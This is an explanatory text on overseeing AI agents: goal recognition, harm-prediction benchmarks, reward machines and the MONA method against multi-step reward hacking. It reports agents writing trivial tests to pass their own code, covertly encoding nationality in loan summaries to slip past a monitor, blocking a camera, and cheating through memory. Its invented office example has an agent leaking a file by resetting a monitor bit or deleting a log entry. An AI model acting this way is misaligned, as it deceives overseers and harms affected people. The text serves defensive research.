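Accuracy depends on how well the planner estimates costs. In one task, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an exact planner, the true word was always among the most likely, but each problem took 20 to 35 minutes. With a fast planner, each problem took less than a minute, but the true word was never among the most likely when 10% of the actions were observed, and was among them in 73% of problems when all the actions were observed.

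A method that needs less computation uses *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has completed. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) adds a version that gives less weight to landmarks shared by several goals, because they are weaker evidence of which goal the agent has.

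*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compared the simpler landmark score with language models that had no special training or examples. The models received a formal description of the task, a list of possible goals (14.5 on average) and some of the actions. The table gives accuracy first and precision in brackets. A result is accurate if the true goal is among the goals the recogniser ranks highest. Precision also depends on how many goals are in that set, so an accurate set of five scores one fifth.

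| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% (39.4%) | 67.3% (27.6%) | 47.3% (14.9%) | 44.3% (16.4%) |
| 50% | 69.0% (63.7%) | 76.7% (54.3%) | 45.5% (32.1%) | 36.4% (22.6%) |
| 100% | 98.8% (89.1%) | 96.9% (94.2%) | 78.5% (66.3%) | 44.8% (32.1%) |

Given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B had the highest accuracy, but it returned about five goals on average, so its precision was lower than the landmark-based method's. GPT-4o was no more accurate with all the actions than with 10% of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge of which goals are likely and did not combine the evidence from the actions.

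Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, did better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The prompt required scores before any written explanation, but GPT-OSS-20B still generated several times as much text per problem, so it may have reasoned more before giving its scores. Gusmão and colleagues did not test whether asking for the reasoning first would help the other models.

These results may overstate how early a recogniser could give a warning. In both studies, the observed actions were a random sample from the whole plan rather than its first actions. A 10% sample can therefore include the last and most revealing action, which a checker would not see until the agent proposed it.

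### Predicting harm from a prefix

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests prediction from the beginning of a plan. It contains 1,000 written action sequences, half of which lead to an unethical act. Each sequence stops before the first openly unethical step. In one example, an agent publishes the criteria for university admissions, changes their weights, and discusses which applicants suit which staff. Each step is normal, but together they prepare the agent to favour applicants with ties to particular staff.

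The benchmark uses the *F1 score*, which combines the share of harmful sequences that a recogniser flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Recogniser | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| Classifier trained on the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B | 0.774 |
| Flagging every sequence | 0.667 |
| Qwen3Guard models, built to detect unsafe text | 0.175–0.261 |

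The smallest general model in the test, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, which suggests that it flagged every sequence. The guard models scored much lower because they missed most of the harmful sequences. Letting Qwen models reason before they answered lowered their average scores, in one case by 0.208.

The figure for people somewhat overstates ordinary performance, because the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3. GPT-5 mini wrote all the sequences, and its harmful ones may contain clues that real agents' actions would lack. The researchers replaced phrases such as "frame as" for this reason.

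Even the best of these scores would lead to many false alarms if harm were rare. An F1 score does not determine the likelihood ratio, so this example assumes that precision and recall are equal. Gemma3-27B would then flag 83.9% of harmful sequences, and 83.9% of its flags would be correct. Since half the sequences are harmful, it would also flag 16.1% of the harmless ones, giving a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, about one in 190 of its alarms would be correct. Under the same assumption, about one in 100 alarms raised by people would be correct.

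## Rewards that depend on history

Training, unlike blocking an action, changes the agent's policy. It usually does this through a *Markovian reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. Such a reward has the same weakness as a memoryless rule.

Suppose the office agent's state $s$ does not record whether it has read the confidential file, so that reading and searching both leave $s$ unchanged. Let $R(s,a)$ be any Markovian reward and $G$ the discounted return of a two-step run. Then

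$$G(\text{read, send}) - G(\text{read, search}) = \gamma\,[R(s,\text{send}) - R(s,\text{search})] = G(\text{search, send}) - G(\text{search, search}).$$

After a read, the agent therefore gains exactly as much from sending a message instead of searching as it does after a search. Any reward that discourages the leak discourages the harmless message equally. The designer could penalise reading instead, but that would again amount to a ban on reading.

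### Attaching rewards to histories

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) studies *non-Markovian rewards*, which are functions $R(s_0, \dots, s_n)$ of all the states so far. In one example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for the coffee beforehand.

Nobody can list a reward for every possible history, so they attach numbers to formulas in a past-time temporal logic. At each step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. If the state records the latest action, three formulas give the office agent the rewards used earlier:

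| Formula | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is reading and has not read before. | 2 |
| The agent is sending and has never read. | 1 |
| The agent is sending and has read at some point. | −10 |

The wording of a formula can change what the agent has reason to do. Rewarding every state in which a goal holds encourages the agent to keep it true, while rewarding only the first such state does not. A designer can also reward speed by giving separate rewards for responding to a request within one step, within two, and within three, so that a response within one step earns all three.

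Standard methods for finding the best policy assume that rewards are Markovian. Bacchus and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that labels each state with as much history as the formulas need. The office agent needs only a label for whether it has read the file.

### The reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed writing the reward itself as a finite automaton. The same researchers revised the definition in *Reward Machines* (2020). In its simplest form, a *reward machine* has

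- a finite set $U$ of machine states, with a starting state $u_0$,
- a transition function $\delta_u$, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred,
- a reward function $\delta_r$, which gives a number from the same information.

A separate *labelling function* detects the events. Some machines have terminal states, which end the run. The general form can output a reward function instead of a number, for example to penalize a robot for the force it uses.

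The machine for the office agent has two states:

| Machine state | read | send | search |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: has not read | 2, go to $u_1$ | 1, stay | 0, stay |
| $u_1$: has read | 0, stay | −10, stay | 0, stay |

For the sequence "send, read, search, send", the rewards are 1, 2, 0 and −10, which total −7. The agent sends twice from the same world state $s$ and gets different rewards, so the reward is non-Markovian in $s$. It is Markovian in the pair $(s,u)$, because sending always earns 1 in $(s,u_0)$ and −10 in $(s,u_1)$. These pairs are the states of a product automaton, and any ordinary learning algorithm can use them. The agent's policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s,u)$, so the agent still needs the machine state after training.

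The agent receives the −10 when it sends, so it has to look ahead to account for that penalty when deciding whether to read. Including the later penalty in the score for reading would be a form of non-myopic approval.

A reward machine is a finite automaton, so it cannot compare the number of orders with the number of refunds if those numbers have no upper limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) proposes machines with counters for such tasks.

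### Learning for every machine state at once

A learning agent could treat $(s,u)$ as an ordinary state and ignore how the machine works. *Q-learning*, a standard method, keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ of the return from each action and updates it after each step:

$$q(s,u,a) \leftarrow q(s,u,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a') - q(s,u,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update.

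Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, CRM (*counterfactual experiences for reward machines*), uses the reward machine to learn more from each step. It calculates what the reward and next machine state would have been from every machine state, and learns from all the results.

Suppose the office agent sends a message before reading anything, all estimates start at 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The actual experience raises $q(s,u_0,\text{send})$ to 0.5, and the calculated experience lowers $q(s,u_1,\text{send})$ to −5. The agent has sent only a harmless message, but it has begun to learn the penalty for a leak.

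This works because the world responds the same way whatever the machine state. If a recipient would respond differently to a message containing the file's contents, the world state has to include those contents, and a harmless message is no longer an accurate substitute.

With a table of estimates, CRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. HRM, an alternative, learns a separate policy for each transition between machine states and another policy to choose among those policies. It often learns faster at first, but it can settle on a worse policy. For example, a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office may learn to use the nearest coffee machine, even if another one makes the whole trip shorter.

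The researchers compared both methods with a baseline that also had the machine state but learned only from actual experiences.

| Task | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries and patrols in a small office grid | Learned more slowly | Quickly found optimal policies | Fast start, suboptimal result |
| Ten crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like grid | Far behind | Much better than the baseline | Good policies quickly, often suboptimal |
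| Touching coloured balls in a given order, ten tasks | Behind both methods | Best result | Faster start, worse result |
| Simulated robot running back and forth for 1,000 steps | No better than random after 30 million training steps | 9 laps on average | About 6 laps |
| The same robot running to a distant point | Sparse rewards made learning difficult | About 120 steps in some runs, but unreliable | Under 90 steps |

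CRM did poorly on the last task because only the final stage gives a large reward. Imagining the robot in other stages rarely produces a reward if the robot never gets that far. HRM gives an extra reward for completing each stage.

The extra updates take computing time. Learning all the crafting tasks together took 49 minutes with CRM, 62 minutes with HRM and 1.3 minutes with the baseline. Each method had the same amount of interaction with the environment, so these times do not measure how long each needs to reach a given level of performance.

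The baseline also had the machine state, so the experiments measure the benefit of using the machine's structure. They do not measure how much an agent gains from a record of the past, or how often it breaks a rule such as "never step on a decoration" during training.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policies. It helped CRM and the baseline in the grid worlds but not in the tasks with continuous movement. In their coffee task, breaking a decoration ends the run and earns the robot 0 under the original reward, but 0.9 or 1.0 under the shaped reward. The robot still does best by delivering the coffee without breaking a decoration, because that earns more in total. A positive reward for a single action does not mean the designer approves of it.

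### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks have no suitable Markovian reward, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of runs. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. No Markovian reward makes the four constant policies, one for each direction, better than all others.

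A smaller example shows why. Suppose an agent writes one date in a report's heading and another in its footer. It may put the day first or the month first, but it must use the same format in both places. If the state at the footer does not record the format in the heading, a policy's value is the sum of one number for each choice. Writing D for day first and M for month first,

$$V(DD) + V(MM) = V(DM) + V(MD).$$

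The two consistent policies therefore cannot both be better than the two inconsistent ones. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the agent must choose different actions in two states.

Their algorithm finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it in a single state. In tests on small, randomly generated environments, nearly every setting included some tasks with no suitable reward, so the problem also arises outside specially constructed cases. Tasks became harder to express as their acceptable policies became less alike.

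*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to rewards that are Markovian in the original state space. Adding a machine state changes that space. A machine that stores the heading's format can penalise a different format in the footer, and one that stores the first direction can penalise any change of direction.

Another approach is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of rewards can characterise it. For the dates, a designer could require the day-first format to be equally common in headings and footers. Among deterministic policies, only DD and MM pass. But an agent that tosses a coin for each date also passes on average, even though its heading and footer formats differ in half of its reports.

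### Limits that memory does and does not remove

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extend these results to three broad kinds of objective. Because training seldom finds the best policy, they require a reward to rank all policies correctly. If a reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markovian reward always exists as long as that policy is deterministic and depends only on the state.

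Suppose one option earns 5 for certain, and another earns 11 or nothing with equal probability. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the gamble, which is worth 5.5 on average. A designer who wants the agent to avoid risk might instead value a total reward $g$ at $\sqrt{g}$, which makes the safe option worth 2.24 and the gamble worth 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a discount factor $\gamma \ge 0.5$, no other Markovian reward can give every conceivable run a return equal to such a function of its original return.

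A record of the total so far solves this in runs of limited length without discounting. If the stored total is $g$ and the next reward is $r$, the machine can pay

$$\sqrt{g+r} - \sqrt{g}.$$

Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the square root of the final total. A finite machine is enough if only finitely many totals are possible. This construction is not in Skalse and Abate's paper, but it fits their observation that the limitation can disappear when only one history leads to each state.

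Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can rank policies by several objectives only if the ranking uses a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, a limit on average cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. Adding a machine state does not remove this restriction, because the theorem applies to any state space. However, a Markovian reward can express a limit on each run's cost if the state records the remaining budget.

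An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. In a known environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. A history of the agent's actions does not supply the missing information about what the environment allows.

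The assistant that leaks a secret bit through its greeting presents another difficulty. Neither paper discusses it, but the argument about dates applies. One leaky assistant says "Hi" for 0 and "Hello" for 1, and another does the reverse. For any reward that scores each run separately,

$$V(\text{leaky}) + V(\text{reverse}) = V(\text{always Hi}) + V(\text{always Hello}).$$

Taken together, the two leak-free assistants produce the same four combinations of bit and greeting as the two leaky ones, with the same probabilities, so no such reward can rank both leak-free assistants above both leaky ones. Adding memory does not help because the two values of the bit, unlike the two dates, occur in different runs.

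### Learned machines and mistaken events

Researchers have developed ways to learn a reward machine from an agent's experience when nobody has written one. The methods that Toro Icarte and colleagues reviewed all assume that the labelling function recognises events correctly. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses labelling functions that are sometimes wrong.

Such mistakes matter more when they change a machine's state, because the state affects later rewards. Suppose the detector mistakes a search for a read 1% of the time. In a run of 100 searches, the machine wrongly enters $u_1$ with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ and then penalises every message for the rest of the run. If the detector instead misses a real read, every later leak earns 1 until the agent reads the file again and the detector detects that read. If the detector always misses some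 way of opening the file, an agent that finds this way can learn to use it.

Language models can now do some of the design work. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to generate reward machines. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to divide a task into short stages and provide rewards for each. It argues that earlier methods, which wrote one reward for a whole task, produced complicated functions and often needed human feedback or extensive search. With either approach, designers still need to check that the rewards match what they want. Toro Icarte and colleagues say this check is needed for reward machines in general, because an agent may still find an unintended way to earn a high reward.

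### When breaking the rule still pays

Even a correct machine only puts a price on a leak. Suppose a message sent after reading costs the agent 10, but an outside partner replies five steps later and the reply completes a task worth 20. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the leak is worth

$$-10 + 0.95^5 \times 20 \approx 5.5$$

to the agent. If its alternatives are worth nothing, it does better by breaking the rule whenever the penalty is below about 15.5. If the detector notices only half of all leaks, the penalty has to be above 31.

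How the machine applies the penalty also matters. Suppose each leaked message brings an immediate benefit of 1:

| What the machine does | When leaking pays |
|---|---|
| Charges 10 for every leak | Never |
| Charges 10 for the first leak only | When the agent can leak more than 10 messages (without discounting) |
| Ends the run at the first leak, with no charge | When the rest of the run is worth less than 1 |

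Under the last design, an agent with one action left has nothing to lose by leaking.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a penalty that is large enough for a class of tasks. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every later step. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and a bad action makes a violation certain within $H$ steps.

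1. After the bad action, the agent can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ forever. This is worth at most $\dfrac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - \gamma^H C}{1-\gamma}$.
2. After a safe action, it can avoid violations forever and earn at least $\dfrac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$.
3. The safe action is certain to be better if
$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

The table below gives the required penalties for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The last column converts the endless penalty into a single penalty of the same value, applied at the moment of the violation.

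| Steps before the violation | Penalty per step | Equivalent single charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The penalty has to grow with the delay because discounting makes distant punishments count for less. The bound also assumes that the violation is certain. If a bad action leads to a violation only one time in 1,000, a penalty that just meets the bound would be far too small.

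An enormous penalty may make the agent avoid useful actions that carry any risk at all. *ROSARL* (2023) instead estimates a suitable penalty while the agent learns, and applies the latest estimate whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state. Until the estimate is high enough, the agent may still gain by breaking the rule.

A checker that reads the same machine state can instead block every message while the machine is in $u_1$, whether the leak would earn the agent 20 or 20,000. The designer doesn't need to know how much the agent could gain from a leak, but the block still depends on the detector registering the read.

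## What approval-based training must carry from step to step

An agent may leak a file to get a reward several steps later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a way to train agents so that later rewards don't affect which action they choose. The method's name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

The method targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action scores well, such as an answer that flatters the user. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent's undesired strategy includes at least two steps that are all needed for the high total reward, and none is enough alone. For example, an agent that writes the tests for its own code could write very easy tests, then write code that passes only those. The easy tests earn little unless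 the code exploits them, and the bad code would fail proper tests.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted scores

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return, which includes all later rewards. A MONA agent in state $s$ chooses the action $a$ that maximises only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the *non-myopic approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer when the agent takes them.

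Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future value of acting optimally, the agent's policy is optimal too. If it equals the future value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as that expert. A human overseer's scores will be less accurate than either, so the agent will miss good strategies that people don't understand. The paper's example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so they would have been unlikely to approve it.

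Approval can come from a person, a trained model or a long investigation, but it must not depend on the observed results of the agent's action. Otherwise, an overseer who saw a hack end in a high reward could give the hack's first step a high score, and the later reward would still influence the agent.

### Why the agent has no reason to prepare a hack

The main theorem uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a *control incentive* on a quantity if it could gain by controlling that quantity directly. Under Everitt and colleagues' 2021 criterion, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through the quantity, to a reward that it maximises.

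Let $s_i$ be the state that the action $a_i$ directly affects. Under ordinary training, every later reward $r_j$ counts, and there is a path to each of them:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for $a_i$ count. No path leads from a later state or reward to either of these scores, so the agent has a control incentive only on $s_i$ and the two scores.

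The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. The theorem also applies only to incentives that training creates. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a goal from another source might pursue a hack that its training never rewarded.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks designed to elicit multi-step reward hacking. In the first two tasks, both methods gave the same reward for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected training on the first.

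| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Trivial tests and wrong code | Varied tests and better code |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Summaries that secretly encode nationality | Decisions that don't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

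In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to consider how much they covered. The solution earned a reward for passing the agent's own tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was asked to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's solution called Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs, the ordinary agents earned more training reward, but the MONA agents did better on separate tests of good quality.

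The theorem does not fully explain this result, because trivial tests can be correct. Lindner, a co-author of the paper, told the podcast host Filan (2025) that he thinks the scoring model also gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If good and trivial tests had scored the same, MONA would not have pushed the model being trained toward either kind, and the result would have depended on which tests that model tended to write at first.

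In the loan task, the agent summarised an application and then decided from the summary alone. The task was designed so that the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision in every case and cash flow did so in only 70%. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

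MONA agents scored about 0.4. Ordinary agents scored higher and received almost no penalties from the monitor. To find out why, the researchers changed the nationality on each application but kept everything else the same, including the correct decision. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores did not change. The data marked English applicants' applications for rejection, and the ordinary agents had learned to describe these applicants in a more negative tone, which then influenced the decision. A single negative summary looks like normal caution, so the researchers had to compare two runs to see that the tone depended on nationality.

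The third task is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earns a reward of 1, and the camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The intended behaviour is to push in one box, but the agent can hack the task by blocking the camera and pushing in more than one. The approval came from the value function of an agent that behaves as intended, sometimes with random noise added to imitate a worse overseer. When the agent maximised rewards over more than one step, hacking became more common as this horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe.

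MONA might prevent hacking only by keeping an agent from discovering the hack. To rule this out, the researchers started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the agent to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

### When approval depends on results

Hacking came back when Farquhar and colleagues changed the source of approval in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval score. The frozen copy never learned, so the agent could not coordinate with its own later steps. Instead, the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the decisions once again depended on the applicant's nationality.

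The paper ranks sources of approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is an overseer who asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, but this is also the most restrictive. The main experiments used an overseer who estimates an action's usefulness without watching what follows. A prediction market is riskier. Traders who spot the hidden nationality would expect a high reward and bid high, and the overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the traders liked it. The approval that depends most on results comes from an overseer who plays out the whole run and uses the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

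Filan points out that the danger is greatest when an overseer has intermediate foresight, enough to foresee the high reward but not how the agent gets it. An overseer who can't foresee the reward won't approve the first step of a hack, and neither will one who foresees both the reward and the method. Lindner thinks such partial foresight is uncommon when people judge actions themselves, but agrees that it could occur with a prediction market.

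### Evidence since 2025

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on language models only in two-step tasks, and Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid with the camera. In the data the original researchers released, ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath recalculated these figures but did not rerun the training.

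Heath then replaced the perfect approval with scores from two trained classifiers. One predicts the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval is the first minus the second. The best agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has learned so little of the task has probably not had time to learn the hack either, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

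Other recent work measures how often finished models hack during long tasks. It doesn't test MONA, but it helps show how much hacking there is for a method like MONA to prevent.

- *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded runs. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after legitimate work, so checks at the start or end would miss it.
- *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found attempts of 30 to 40 steps or more on very long programming tasks. Fifteen of the 20 tasks had at least one run with an attempt, though no attempt earned any reward.
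- *SpecBench* (2026) expresses reward hacking by coding agents as a gap in percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. The attempts in *SWE-Marathon* suggest that multi-step hacking has since become a practical problem, although the benchmark's safeguards held.

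### Harm from steps that each earn approval

The theorem rules out one reason for an agent to take a harmful sequence of steps, but the sequence can still occur if each step earns approval on its own. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find the first step of a hack "by accident" if that step also scores well in the short term. They think this is unlikely in the real world, because undesirable strategies that look good are hard to find without planning.

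Breaking a rule about the order of actions can be much easier. The following example is invented, and none of these papers contains a similar one. The office agent has to send a report within three actions and must never send anything after reading the confidential file. It first gathers material by either reading the file or searching public sources. At each later step, it can send the report, which ends the run, or wait. The confidential file has better figures, so an overseer who doesn't know the rule scores reading at 0.7 and searching at 0.5. Sending the report scores 1 and waiting scores 0. These scores include the immediate reward and the approval, and the agent picks the action with the higher score at each step.

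We can compare three approvers. The first sees only the proposed action. The second also sees the monitor state, a single bit that records whether the agent has read the file, and gives −10 to sending after the agent has read it. The third also knows the winning region for both requirements together, and gives −10 to any action that leads out of it.

| The approver has | read | search | send after search | send after read | Resulting run |
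|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the action only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | read, send |
| the monitor state too | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | −10 | read, wait, wait |
| the winning region too | −10 | 0.5 | 1 | −10 | search, send |

With the first approver, the agent leaks the file without planning to. With the second, it leaks nothing but misses the deadline. The second approver has no reason to object when the agent proposes to read, because the bit is still 0. Once the bit is 1, the agent can't send the report without breaking the rule. Only the third approver gives the read a lower rating in time.

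The first approver could also make this task safe by always scoring reading below searching. But that would effectively ban reading, discouraging the agent from opening the file even after the report had been sent.

Under the second approver, an ordinary agent would do better than a MONA agent. It would add up the scores over the run, get 0.7 for reading and waiting and 1.5 for searching and sending, and choose to search. MONA removes this foresight to prevent hacking, so the overseer has to supply it. A careful person who knows the rule and the deadline would do so without formal computation. The winning region becomes useful when there are too many rules or possible events for a person to think through at every step.

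Lindner expects MONA to work mainly because the early steps of a hack usually look strange, so the overseer scores them lower than normal work. That seems plausible when the early step is blocking a camera. But reading a relevant file is a sensible way to start a report, and here it gets the higher score.

### What each carried item fixes

The overseer can therefore need information that the proposed action doesn't contain. This table matches four pieces of that information to the harms discussed earlier. The matches are inferred from those results, and nobody has tested them in training.

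| Item | Harm it helps to prevent | Harm it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor state | Forbidden orders, missing approvals, repeated refunds | Early steps that make a later violation or failure unavoidable |
| Remaining budget | Totals that exceed a limit | Spending that leaves too little for the task |
| Distance from doomed states | Steps after which the agent can't be sure of finishing safely | Events missing from the model of the environment |
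| Log across runs | Harms divided between runs or agents | Leaks that depend on what the agent would have said otherwise |

The remaining budget is one kind of monitor state, but an approver that checks only the remaining budget can also intervene too late. Suppose an agent has \$10 for articles and needs one that costs \$4. After it buys two others at \$3 each, it has \$4 left. The approver would accept a third \$3 article, which leaves \$1 and makes the task impossible. To prevent this, the approver has to reserve \$4 until the agent has bought the article it needs.

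To score an action, the approver only needs to know whether it could lead to a doomed state, meaning one outside the winning region. An overseer who can't check every action can also use the distance, which is the smallest number of actions that could take the agent out of the winning region. At a distance of $d$, the agent can take any $d-1$ actions unchecked and stay in the region. At the start of the report task the distance is 1, so the overseer has to check the first action. After a search the distance is 2, because the agent would have to wait twice to miss the deadline.

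An approver that has the winning region still needs the monitor state. If a colleague pastes part of the file into the agent's chat, every action leads to a violation of at least one requirement. The winning region alone then gives the approver no reason to prefer a late report to a leaked one. With the monitor state, the approver can penalize the leak more heavily.

Some agents keep notes from one run to the next. If the monitor state resets when a run ends, an agent can read the file on Monday, save its contents in its notes and send them on Tuesday, when the bit is 0 again. The record should therefore last at least as long as the agent's own memory. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows that behaviour can carry over through memory. Three models played series of ten word-guessing games that had a hidden way to cheat, and their memory lasted through each series. The models often took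 several games to discover the cheat, but once a model had cheated, it almost certainly did so again. An approver with a log of the earlier games would know to look more closely after the first cheat.

The agent's policy needs these items too, just as it needs the state of a reward machine.

### Whether the agent would tamper with the record

A stored record gives the agent something new to manipulate. If clearing the bit makes a later message acceptable, an agent might learn to clear it. We can use the same kind of diagram to check whether it has an incentive to do so. The agent's action can change the stored state, which affects the approval of later actions. With one-step optimisation, those later scores don't count towards the current action's reward, so the agent has no incentive to change the record for later use.

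With a longer horizon, the later scores count and the incentive can return. Suppose the office agent can also start a new session, which sets the bit back to 0 but leaves the file's contents in the agent's notes. The second approver considers this pointless and gives it −0.1. These are the agent's best options after reading the file:

| Horizon | Value of waiting | Value of starting a new session | Choice |
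|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | −0.1 | wait |
| Two steps | 0 | −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 | new session, then send |

Reading the file, starting a new session and sending the report is worth 1.6 in total, while searching and sending is worth 1.5. An agent that optimizes over all three steps would therefore plan the leak from the beginning. This is multi-step reward hacking, and the carried bit did not prevent it because the agent could reset the bit.

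Under one-step optimisation, the agent has no motive to tamper with the approver's state for the sake of later steps, but it could still do so. If the overseer saw a new session as good housekeeping and scored it at 0.1, the one-step agent would start one too, and then send the report. The agent could also gain by tampering within a single action, for example with one command that reads the file and deletes the log entry, if the approver checks the log only afterwards. As with an ordinary monitor, the remedy for both problems is for the approver to update the state itself and keep it out of the agent's reach.

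### Larger steps and what remains

An overseer could avoid storing a record by judging several actions at once. If "read, send" counts as one step, the overseer can see the leak. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step that overseers can evaluate accurately. Lindner recommends the largest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't undo. In his example, an overseer might judge an agent's approach to a problem after an hour, rather than its final result after a day.

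Larger steps let the agent use more of its own foresight. If gathering material and sending the report were a single step, an agent trained with the second approver's scores would compare 0.7 with 1.5 and search, just as the ordinary agent did. But any hack that fits inside the step would also become worth learning, and the overseer would have to consider many more possibilities.

An overseer that judges larger steps still needs a record, for the same reason that a window of recent actions is too short for the office rule. If the overseer judges ten actions at a time, an agent can read the file at the end of one block and send a message at the start of the next. The overseer can catch this if the bit is carried from block to block.

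Single-step reward hacking remains in every version. In the test-writing task, an agent could write good tests and then a solution that hard-codes the expected output for each tested input. Lindner said that this sometimes happened in their experiments, and more often with ordinary training than with MONA, although MONA isn't designed to prevent it. The researchers discouraged it by penalizing long code. They argue that such hacks are easier to detect because everything happens in one step. But the overseer still has to understand the code, and a record of earlier actions helps little with that.
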